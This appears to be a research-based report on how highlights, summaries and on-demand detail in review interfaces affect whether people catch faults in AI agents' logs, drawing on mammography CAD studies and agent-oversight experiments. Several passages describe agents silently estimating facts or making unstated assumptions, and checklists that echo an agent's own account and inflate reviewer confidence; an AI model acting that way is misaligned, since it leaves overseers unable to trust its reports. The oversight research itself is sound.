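In an invented example, a reader catches 90% of the faults that software highlights, 20% of the faults it leaves unmarked, and 50% of all faults when there are no highlights. Highlighting then raises the overall catch rate only if the software marks more than 30/70, or about 43%, of the faults. Marking 60% of them raises the rate to 62%, but marking 30% lowers it to 41%, even though every mark on a real fault helps the reader.

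The break-even share depends heavily on how much the reader neglects the unmarked part of the log:

| Catch rate on unmarked faults | Share that must be marked to break even |
|---|---|
| 45% | 11% |
| 35% | 27% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 5% | 53% |

Real detectors' catch rates fall on both sides of 43%. OAT, the detector trained on successful agent runs, flagged 48% of faulty steps. With the invented reading rates, that would give an overall catch rate of about 54%, barely above the rate for the reader alone. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were omissions, which are hard to highlight because there is no text to mark.

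The formula leaves out the time readers spend checking false marks and the cry-wolf effect those marks can cause. It also assumes that a reader without highlights would find marked and unmarked faults equally often, which is unlikely if software and people find the same faults easy to spot.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

The longest field test of highlighting comes from breast screening, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998, and public insurance programmes began paying extra for it in 2002. By 2015 American clinics used it for most screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015).

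Most of the marks that computer-aided detection (CAD) placed on mammograms were false. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which one widely used product marked around 90% of cancers but averaged two marks per case. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks.

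Alberdi and colleagues studied what readers do when such software misses a cancer. They gave 20 experienced film readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many that the software got wrong. The readers performed so poorly that the researchers had 19 others read the same cases without marks, to see whether the cases were simply hard.

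| | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% recalled | 90% recalled |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy cases recalled by mistake | 10% | 14% |

The cases were hard, since even readers without marks missed about a third of the cancers. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers with marks recalled it less than half as often as readers without marks. They also did worse when the software had marked the wrong place, as attentional tunneling would predict. They had a lower recall rate for correctly marked cancers and a lower overall rate of false recalls, but both differences could be due to chance.

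The two groups contained different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the first. A panel of six experienced readers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the group that saw marks caught 33% of the unmarked cancers and the group that saw no marks caught 54%, so the gap remained.

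The readers had reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial with the same software, in which each set of 60 cases had only one or two cancers among its 7 to 13 unmarked cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers about the change. Few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

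Alberdi and colleagues give two possible explanations for the misses. When there were no marks, readers may have stopped searching sooner, or they may have seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The second is a shift to a stricter criterion, which causes misses but also reduces false recalls. Among healthy cases with no marks, readers with the software wrongly recalled 6%, compared with 12% for those without it.

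The results also show how much the break-even formula leaves out. Readers without marks already recalled 90% of the cancers that the software marked correctly, so correct marks could have raised that rate by at most 10 points. On the cancers the software left unmarked, the absence of marks could lower the rate by up to 46 points. Software that highlights faults people would find anyway can therefore improve detection only slightly, but it can reduce it much more for the faults it leaves unmarked.

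With good software, the loss can be too small to notice. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers correctly, and those marks make no difference to readers. If readers lose as much on the remaining cancers as they did here, about 18 points on average, the overall catch rate falls by only about two points. In the earlier trial, the software missed about 16 of 60 cancers, and marks had no significant effect on the average catch rate of the 50 readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis that found both gains and losses within that average, which varied with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

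### Computer-aided detection in ordinary practice

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied CAD in real clinics, using 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American sites, seven of which introduced the software during the study. After its introduction, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, as NEJM Clinician reports, so about 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer received an abnormal result. The share of abnormal results that turned out to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, which meant clinics followed up about 31 women for each cancer instead of 24. Biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

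A larger study of newer, digital mammograms found less harm but still no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist et al., 2015) analyzed more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). But it helped radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous, though not more invasive cancers.

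Neither study assigned clinics or women at random, so clinics with CAD may have differed in other ways. One comparison in the larger study reduces this problem because it includes only radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (England and Jiang, 2015) reports that these radiologists' sensitivity was lower with CAD.

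Other studies found that the software helped radiologists detect more cancers. In 2008, a group led by Gromet found that it raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 older mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers screening had missed. The software correctly marked 16 of the 31. With its help, the share of cancers the radiologists identified rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 17% to 24%.

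Those two increases nearly cancel out in the detection score *d′*, which is about 0.5 both with and without the software. The marks seem to have made the radiologists more willing to recall women in general, without making them much better at choosing whom to recall. A clinic could have achieved a similar effect by telling its radiologists to be more cautious.

Newer systems work differently. In the MASAI trial, the AI scored whole scans and marked areas only on high-scoring ones, and cancer detection rose with hardly any more false positives. The older results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of today's software, but they are still useful evidence of how readers respond to its mistakes, because readers can rely on an accurate system as readily as on an inaccurate one.

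### Following an agent's choices

An agent can direct a reviewer's attention even if the display highlights nothing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents that operate graphical interfaces, meaning web pages with buttons and forms. They built websites that each contained one of 16 dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. Participants could pause the recording, or skip ahead to show that they disagreed with the agent.

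Participants avoided manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, because participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, whether or not they had noticed the manipulation. Participants reported not noticing a dark pattern slightly more often when overseeing (66% of the time) than when working alone (59%).

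Interviews suggest that attentional tunneling was the reason. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent selected or the tab it opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The agent's choice acted like a highlight on one item, and these participants did not read the alternatives that would have shown whether the choice was good.

Pausing to ask for confirmation helped, but not reliably. In earlier tests without human overseers, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Participants did worst in exactly those five tasks:

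| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

In the other 11 tasks, at least 90% of overseers avoided the manipulation. A pause shows the reviewer when to look but may not show what to look at. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough. Someone whose own money was at stake might also look around the page more than these participants, who watched recordings.

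Tang and colleagues suggest highlighting directly on the web page so that people don't have to switch between the page and a text panel about the agent's plan. One participant also wanted the agent to highlight the important terms. Highlights might draw attention to a box that is already ticked, but they could narrow attention further if the software misses the box. The researchers did not test on-page highlighting.

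### Highlighted words and code

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested highlights on text written by a language model. The researchers gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and had them decide for themselves. Half of the AI answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers. A second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's claims and arguments, with an uncertainty score for each. A fourth saw the words in shades of red, darker where the model's choice of word was more uncertain.

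| Display | Agreed with the AI | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each claim or argument | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, but the shaded words made them agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right, and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The effects of these two changes on accuracy cancelled out in this experiment. In a log where nearly all of an agent's work is sound, the same shift would make a reviewer more accurate on average, but they would catch 43% of wrong answers instead of 48%.

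People who saw the diagram searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw plain answers, and clicked fewer of the links supplied with the answer. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. The diagram reduced checking even though it also made people somewhat less confident in their own answers.

The highlights may have failed partly because they marked the wrong thing. A model's uncertainty about a word can be high because several words would do equally well, and it can be low even when the word is false. Villavicencio and colleagues used common uncertainty measures without selecting them for quality, and they note that models are often overconfident when wrong. Perplexity, a similar measure, was also poor at locating agents' mistakes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against these highlights than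 against highlighting in general. People still agreed more with answers that had these highlights.

*Spotlight* is a tool that picks out the parts of a large code change that most need human review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that, on a test set of 298 code changes, 208 of them with known problems, Spotlight was 3.3 times as good at locating defects as an AI reviewer working from a simple prompt. It also took under a minute, compared with nearly six for the AI reviewer. But its precision and recall (the catch rate) were modest in absolute terms, and the comparison did not measure how its marks affected reviewers. If reviewers stopped reading the rest of the change, Spotlight could easily fall below the break-even share.

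Eye tracking could show whether highlighting changes how much attention readers give to unmarked entries. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of how people review code labelled as written by a language model, explains the method. Researchers divide the screen into areas and count a fixation when the eye rests for more than 200 milliseconds, which indicates that the person is processing what is there. To test highlighting, they would compare the time readers spend on unmarked entries in a highlighted log with the time they spend on the same entries in a plain log. The Magentic-UI experiment included highlights along with other features, so it can't isolate their effect.

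### Graded marks or on-off marks

Graded highlighting uses darker colours or larger marks where the software has stronger evidence. Later versions of the mammography software did this, and radiologists were more likely to respond to the emphasised marks. This helps if the software's scores are good. In the medical experiment, words were also shaded by score, and participants could set the threshold for highlighting, but the scores were weak and accuracy did not improve. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others disliked it.

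One advantage of grading for logs is that it keeps entries just below the threshold visible, such as the agent's bad decision in the cryptocurrency run. But it doesn't help with a fault that scores low, such as the Hartley search, because a pale entry can reassure the reader just as an unmarked one does.

Software can also show a message beside an image or text instead of marking it. Marks drawn on a mammogram capture attention and cover tissue, so Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a message beside the image saying that it might contain a cancer. As their title indicates, changing the message affected how many cancers people detected. A message about a whole run, such as "this run may contain a misdirected email", would give a log reviewer a reason to search without pointing to one entry. It would save less time than highlighting, because the reviewer would still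 have to find the fault.

### Marks before or after a first reading

The software could show highlights only after the reviewer has read the log without them. If that first reading is as careful as it would be in a plain log, the highlights can only add to what the reviewer finds. With the invented figures, the catch rate on unhighlighted faults would stay at 50% instead of falling to 20%. Software that highlights 30% of the faults would then raise the overall catch rate to 62%, whereas showing the highlights immediately lowered it to 41%.

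*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that American rules require radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the software's marks. It also describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which computer-aided detection (CAD) increased the number of cancers found by 19.5% and raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologist detected 41 of the 49 lesions without CAD, and the software's marks added the other eight. The software detected 40 of the 49.

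An increase measured this way can overstate the software's benefit. If radiologists know that marks are coming, they may search less carefully beforehand, and the increase then includes cancers they would otherwise have found themselves. This could help explain why Fenton and colleagues found no gain when they compared whole clinics. The readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues were also told to look at the films before the marks, yet they recalled only 21% of the unmarked cancers.

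An instruction is weaker than a display that hides the highlights until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The recorded judgements would also let a firm see whether first readings get worse over time. The method suits a single approval prompt or a short run, but not the 10,000-entry log, where a first reading without highlights would take the 56 hours that highlighting was meant to save.

One compromise is to show marks only on request. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that lets readers select a spot on a mammogram and see whether the software found anything there, along with a malignancy rating. This can help readers judge something they have already noticed without drawing their attention away from the rest of the image. But it doesn't help them find what they haven't noticed, which is the main use of a highlight in a long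 log.

### Giving a reason for each mark

A mark with no reason leaves the reviewer to guess why the software made it. In Tang and colleagues' study, 13 of the 22 participants said they had to infer why the agent had made a choice, and this took attention away from the page. A correct and specific reason can help reviewers find faults. When *Looks Fine to Me* tested visible failures, a comment beside the failed checks stated what was wrong with the code, and participants readily found those faults.

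*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites evidence that explanations increase people's reliance on AI recommendations even when the explanations are incorrect. In the medical experiment, participants seem to have used the diagram of claims and arguments in place of some outside checking. A fluent explanation of why an entry is suspicious could lead a reviewer to refuse a sound action, and one explaining why it is safe could do more damage by leading them to approve a harmful action.

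The reason given for a highlight is safer if the reviewer can verify it in the log. A reviewer who sees "Unusual email activity" has to trust the software. "Sent to Hartley Ltd, but entry 3 names Hartley & Sons" takes a few seconds to check and is useful even if the software's overall judgement is wrong. No one appears to have compared these two kinds of reason on agent logs. Both kinds would appear only on entries the software had marked, so neither would help the reviewer find a fault the software missed.

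## Summaries that load detail on request

Lazy loading keeps most of a log out of sight until the reviewer scrolls to it or asks for it, whereas highlighting leaves the whole log on the screen. The term can mean a programming technique that stops a long log from slowing down the browser, or a reading order in which the reviewer sees an overview first and opens the detail behind it only where that seems worth the time.

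Loading detail on request mostly affects how quickly text appears, not how much of it people read, which is affected by the reading order. A viewer can load detail on request and still leave the reviewer to read every entry, or it can load the whole log at once and show only an overview.

### Loading a long log in pieces

Suppose each entry in the 10,000-entry log includes the full result of a tool call and takes up 20 kilobytes on average. To show the whole log at once, the browser would have to fetch and lay out 200 megabytes. A viewer with lazy loading fetches the first 100 entries, about 2 megabytes, and then another 100 whenever the reviewer nears the bottom. Many viewers also drop entries that have scrolled far out of view, so the page never holds more than a few hundred.

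This works well until the reviewer uses the browser's own search, which covers only the text in the page. A reviewer who has loaded 300 entries and searches for "Hartley" is searching 3% of the log. If the only mention is in entry 6,312, the browser reports no matches, as it would if the name appeared nowhere. In a viewer that drops old entries, the search can also miss an entry the reviewer has already read.

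A browser's page search can miss collapsed detail even after it has loaded, because browsers normally skip hidden text unless the page's author has marked it as searchable. A viewer can avoid both problems with its own search box that searches the complete log where it is stored. The search has to cover the detail as well as the summaries, or a search for "Hartley Ltd" will miss an entry whose summary reads "looked up a missing address". The viewer should also show how much of the log is on the page, for example "300 of 10,000 entries loaded".

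### Overview first

*The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives a well-known formula for the reading order: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman offered it as a starting point for designing graphical displays, not as an experimental result.

Suppose the 10,000 entries come from 200 runs of 50 entries each. The overview has one line per run, with the task, the outcome and the number of errors. The reviewer zooms in on one agent's runs, filters them to those that sent emails, and clicks on a run to see its entries. Clicking on an entry shows the full tool result. Shneiderman also says a display should let users relate items to one another, which a reviewer would have to do to find the fault in the invoice log.

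Reading the overview takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds a line, and reading one run in full takes nearly 17 minutes at 20 seconds an entry. A reviewer with six hours can therefore read all 200 lines and open 15 runs. This is much better than spending 56 hours reading every entry, if the lines lead the reviewer to the right 15 runs. If the lines don't help the reviewer choose, the reviewer will find about 7.5% of the faults that only the entries reveal, compared with 11% from spending all six hours reading entries at random.

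The overview line for the invoice run would probably be "Reminders sent to all 23 overdue customers, no errors". It gives the reviewer no reason to open the run.

### Faults that show only in the detail

Take an invented case in which a fault is visible only after the reader opens the detail. If 20% of readers open it, and 70% of those notice the fault, then

0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14,

so 14% of readers catch it. The other 86% consist of 80% who never saw the fault and 6% who saw it and missed it.

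Making the detail clearer can help only the 6% of readers who open it but miss the fault, so it can raise the catch rate to at most 20%. Getting 60% of readers to open the detail would raise the catch rate to 42%, even if they were no better at noticing the fault.

Whether the overview does harm depends on how many faults readers would catch without it. If 35% of readers would have caught the fault in a plain log, at least half must open the detail to match that. The overview may still help readers catch more faults overall, because some are easier to see in a short summary. If readers catch 90% of those and 14% of the faults that appear only in the detail, the overview beats the plain log's 35% once more than 28% of all faults are visible in the summary.

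Readers open the detail when something looks wrong, so loading it on request helps only with faults that leave some sign in the summary. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for long tasks, and heard of several faults that left no such sign. One person found by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another said a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, which they noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

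The 20% and 70% are made up, but partial reading is common. Of the 14 other researchers who later tested the Atlas interface, 13 said they usually skim an agent's output and prioritise what looks important, and two said they read it from beginning to end.

### Errors missed in the full log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, which involved a pizza order, participants found the full log wordy and still missed errors. This is a fair argument for summaries.

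The aquarium task shows how this happened. Participants wanted to know how much a family would save with annual passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen.

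Many participants already treated the log as optional detail. Some looked mainly at the final answer, and others checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. One said they started with the summary and clicked into it when they saw "signs of inaccuracy". An estimated ticket price has no such signs because it looks just like a real one.

### Flowchart, citations or checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written justification with underlined phrases. The specification design was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. If the task was to find a Friday train fare, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. Clicking on part of a summary opened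 the relevant screenshots, with the important areas highlighted, and the full log was always available beside them.

Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Each design had three tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in two of them. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
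| Right answers accepted | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The checklist did best, but each design was tested on different tasks, so the wrong answers in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to spot. The checklist also beat the flowchart by only six judgements. For some tasks, the researchers decided to accept "insufficient information" as correct after seeing that it was a reasonable reading.

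Part of the checklist's advantage may have come from people consulting the full log. They spent longer with the checklist and opened the log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the checklist hard to relate to what the agent had done, and one said they mainly had to go through the whole run themselves. These were complaints about the design, but the extra checking may have improved accuracy.

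The flowchart seems to have failed for the opposite reason. Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to recognise but may not show a mistake in carrying out one of the steps. In the invoice run, for example, "look up addresses, fill in template, send emails" was the right plan.

Participants who opened the detail often opened only some of it. Five did not look at every screenshot when several supported the same piece of evidence, and many believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. On average, participants ranked the original log first among the designs for how well it would help them check an answer, but it came last in overall preference.

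### A linked checklist

In the third, more careful study, twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with a recreation of the original log and four with a new interface. The researchers balanced the tasks between the two. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

The new interface kept the full log and added a checklist linked to it. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A list of assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking an item scrolled to the passage and screenshot behind it and highlighted both.

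Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report percentages and averages, from which the counts in this table can be worked out:

| | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
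| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers found that the new interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy, which rose from 73% to 77%. The result looks worse for oversight in the counts than in the percentages, because participants caught exactly as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the original log. The whole increase came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the original log.

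Among people who recognised a wrong answer, those using the interface did so about 40 seconds sooner, but with 13 cases on each side the difference could be due to chance.

More worryingly, people using the new interface were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. With the original log, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted, and a supervisor could have used that gap to send doubtful cases to someone else. Each confidence average for wrongly accepted answers rests on only 11 judgements, and the 95% interval for the increase with the new interface just excludes zero, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

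### Why the checklist reassured people

The checklist repeated the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand and followed the log even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a green check mark if the log recorded that the agent had met it. A participant who read the log and then saw the check mark may well have treated the mark as independent confirmation.

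A check mark that reflects only the agent's own claim is weak evidence that a run is correct. Suppose an agent claims to have met every requirement in 95% of its correct runs and 90% of its incorrect ones. A reader who initially puts the chance that a run is correct at 50% should raise that estimate only to 51% after seeing all the check marks. An independent check that passed 95% of correct runs and only 20% of incorrect ones would justify raising it to 83%, but its check marks would look the same on the screen.

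The researchers suspect that the green marks, which were highly visible and had only three possible states, raised confidence. One participant doubted the marks because the system appeared "100% confident" in each of them. But the highlights or the page's organised appearance could also have raised confidence.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Most went over the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, then missed an error elsewhere in the run. An interface that makes evidence easier to reach can encourage this, because each successful check feels like progress. Checking the evidence the agent gathered also cannot reveal a source it never looked at. Every participant thought, on at least one task, that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they were trusting that its search was complete and had no way to check.

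Accuracy hardly moved for other reasons too. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces, and they had a lot to learn in a short time. A practised reviewer might get more out of the links, though practice could also make the check marks easier to accept without reading.

The study's annotations were made by hand. In real use, software would have to produce them and would add its own mistakes, so in that respect the study favored the design. But software could also compare the agent's account with an independent record, as the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger does for file histories. The study did not test a checklist of that kind.

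### VibeTrace

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present VibeTrace, an interface for watching and correcting software-writing agents. Before designing it, they interviewed 12 experienced users, who doubted agents' summaries of their own work and preferred to see actions they could verify. VibeTrace therefore builds its overview from recorded actions such as reading a file, editing code or running a command.

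The overview divides each task into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. Each card gives the total running time and cost and has a diagram with a symbol for each action, in order. A symbol's size shows how long the action took, its opacity shows how much text the language model processed, and failed actions are red. Hovering over a symbol shows the action's inputs, output and resulting state, and clicking it opens the matching place in the conversation. Users can also filter the diagram by running time or amount of text processed.

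In the main user study, 20 people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real coding session. They saw five of the sessions in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary text output of OpenCode, the agent software VibeTrace runs on. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the text output.

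Those differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study measured how well people answer questions they are given, about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. A person asked to locate an error already knows there is one and can choose from a short list of possible answers, advantages that a reviewer opening a finished run doesn't have.

The red marks also make some faults easier to find than others. In one example from Yan and colleagues, a user asked the agent to compare two designs and turn the comparison into a web page. The user opened three red symbols in one branch of the run. The first was a search tool's rate limit, which had done no harm. The other two were a command that was too long and a call to a tool the agent didn't have. The overview led the user directly to the cause, which the summary at the final step explained. The agent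 had no permission to write files, so it could not produce the page.

The search for "Hartley" would not have been red, because it returned two matches without an error. It would not have been large or dark either, because it was quick and used few resources. Silent faults in code that passes its checks would look just as ordinary. VibeTrace improves on the green check marks by removing the agent's own account from most of the overview, but it can still emphasise only what is recorded as failed, slow or resource-intensive.

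VibeTrace also makes faults easier to correct. A user can return to an earlier step, correct the agent and let it continue from there, with the original path still visible for comparison. One participant did this after an agent chose a visual style for a web application without asking. This works for files and code the agent can rewrite, but not for an email it has already sent.

### Finding an answer and noticing a fault

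Several other interfaces show an overview before an agent's log. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organised runs by teams of agents into three layers: the overall plan, the actions under each part of it, and the log entries for each action. A language model wrote the summaries and marked which plans and actions had failed. Twelve developers examined one failed run using the layers and another using the log in time order, with 20 minutes for each.

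The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 with the log. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and for planned steps that the agents had skipped. Both are hard to see one entry at a time because the evidence is spread across the run. This is the best support for the idea that an overview can reveal faults as well as hide them. The developers also agreed more often when they used the layers. Of the failures reported for a run, 58% were found by all three people who examined it with the layers, compared with 20% for the log. This agreement could also mean that the marks led everyone to the same places.

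The developers' average confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. They also found more failures, unlike participants in the linked-checklist study, so at least some of the extra confidence may have been justified.

The Atlas interface shows a run as a tree of decisions that starts from the user's goal. Its branches include options the agent postponed or rejected, and clicking on a step opens a card with the reasons and results. The test runs lasted 84 minutes on average and contained 22 postponed options and six rejected ones. The ordinary log also included all of these options, but participants had trouble finding them there. Several people used the rejected options to decide what to investigate next. Showing rejected options is useful for oversight because summaries of an agent's actions usually leave them out.

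Suh and colleagues measured the effect with participants' own ratings, and the median for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0. Such ratings are weak evidence that people would catch more faults, because participants in the linked-checklist study felt more certain but caught the same number.

| Study | People | What they had to do | Result with the new display | Result with the comparison display |
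|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked checklist | 12 | Decide whether an answer was right | 77% correct | 73% correct |
| VibeTrace | 20 | Answer set questions | 95% correct | 76% correct |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | Answer set questions | 93% correct | 80% correct |
| DiLLS | 12 | Find failures in a run that had failed | 3.67 reported | 2.25 reported |
| Atlas | 14 | Review a run, then rate their understanding | 6.0 for decisions | 3.8 for decisions |

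The displays helped most clearly when people already had something to look for. In *AgentGUI*, the questions even came with guidance on where to find the information. The linked-checklist study was the only one in which people had to decide whether anything was wrong in runs that might have been fine, and it found almost no gain. The studies used different interfaces, tasks and comparison displays, so this pattern could be a coincidence. But it is what one would expect if overviews help people find information but do little to help them recognize when they need to look.

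### What the experiments leave mixed together

None of these five experiments isolates lazy loading. Each new display differed from its comparison in several ways at once:

| Study | Changes made together |
|---|---|
| Linked checklist | Requirements, assumptions, check marks, highlights and links; the full log stayed visible |
| VibeTrace | Diagram, grouping into subtasks, red marks, links, and detail on hovering |
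| *AgentGUI* | Separate tabs for different levels of detail, a timeline, and visual cues for each kind of event |
| DiLLS | Three layers, written summaries, failure marks and filters |
| Atlas | Decision tree, cards that open on a click, and six ways to arrange the agent's output |

Better summaries or clearer marks could explain an improvement in any of them, even if the hidden detail contributed nothing or did some harm. The linked checklist is the weakest test of hidden detail, because participants always had the whole log in front of them.

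A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same log with the same summary above each group of entries. Half of the reviewers would see the entries already open, while the rest would have to click to open them. Some faults would be visible in the summaries and some only in the entries. The software would record which entries each person opened, so the invented 20% and 70% could be replaced with measured rates for opening entries and noticing faults. If most misses came from unopened entries, a firm should change the overview, but a better overview would not help people who opened the right entries and still missed the faults.

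### What to show before anyone clicks

Until someone runs that experiment, the arithmetic is a reason to focus on what the reviewer sees without clicking. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study especially liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs conveyed more confidence than the results justified.

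For the invoice run, the overview could read "23 reminders sent; 22 addresses from the customer list, 1 from old correspondence (2 matches)", which would give a reviewer good reason to open that run. If every run has a line like this and the extra words take five seconds to read, they add about 17 minutes a day across 200 runs, so the reviewer can open 14 runs instead of 15. Opening one fewer run is worthwhile if the longer lines make even a few more faults visible.

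The software can list a choice only if it detects that the agent made one. An agent that missed the second Hartley would not report choosing between them, so the safer source is the search result, which contains both matches either way. Some assumptions leave no such record. Two participants in the linked-checklist study worried when the list of assumptions was short or empty, because they thought it was probably missing something. Most readers may take an empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong, as they do an entry without a highlight.

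Some detail should appear automatically. Before an irreversible action, the display could open the relevant entries, so that the approval prompt for the 23 emails would appear with the search for "Hartley" already in view. In the invented case, if the software opened the right detail for half of the otherwise hidden faults, and 70% of readers noticed those, the catch rate would rise from 14% to 42%. If it opened everything, the reviewer would be back to reading the full log.

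## Measuring whether review still catches faults

A firm that has cut its alerts, ranked its log or added highlights still needs to know whether its reviewers find the faults. The figures that review software records automatically are a poor guide to this, because careful and careless reviewers can produce the same figures.

### Approval rates, viewing time and confidence

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether they catch harmful prompts. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 approval prompts, ten of them harmful, and both approve 99%. One refused the ten harmful prompts, while the other refused ten harmless ones and approved every harmful one. Overall accuracy is almost as misleading, since the second reviewer was still right 98% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the same point about software that checks agents' work, and recommends measuring how often the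 checker accepts work that is wrong.

Viewing time is ambiguous too, because a page can be open without anyone reading it, and an experienced reviewer may need less time than a new one. Changes in a reviewer's habits are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. Another warning sign is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

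Each of these changes can also have an innocent cause, such as a clearer display. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking them is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal. If a firm rewarded long viewing times, reviewers could leave the page open and do something else.

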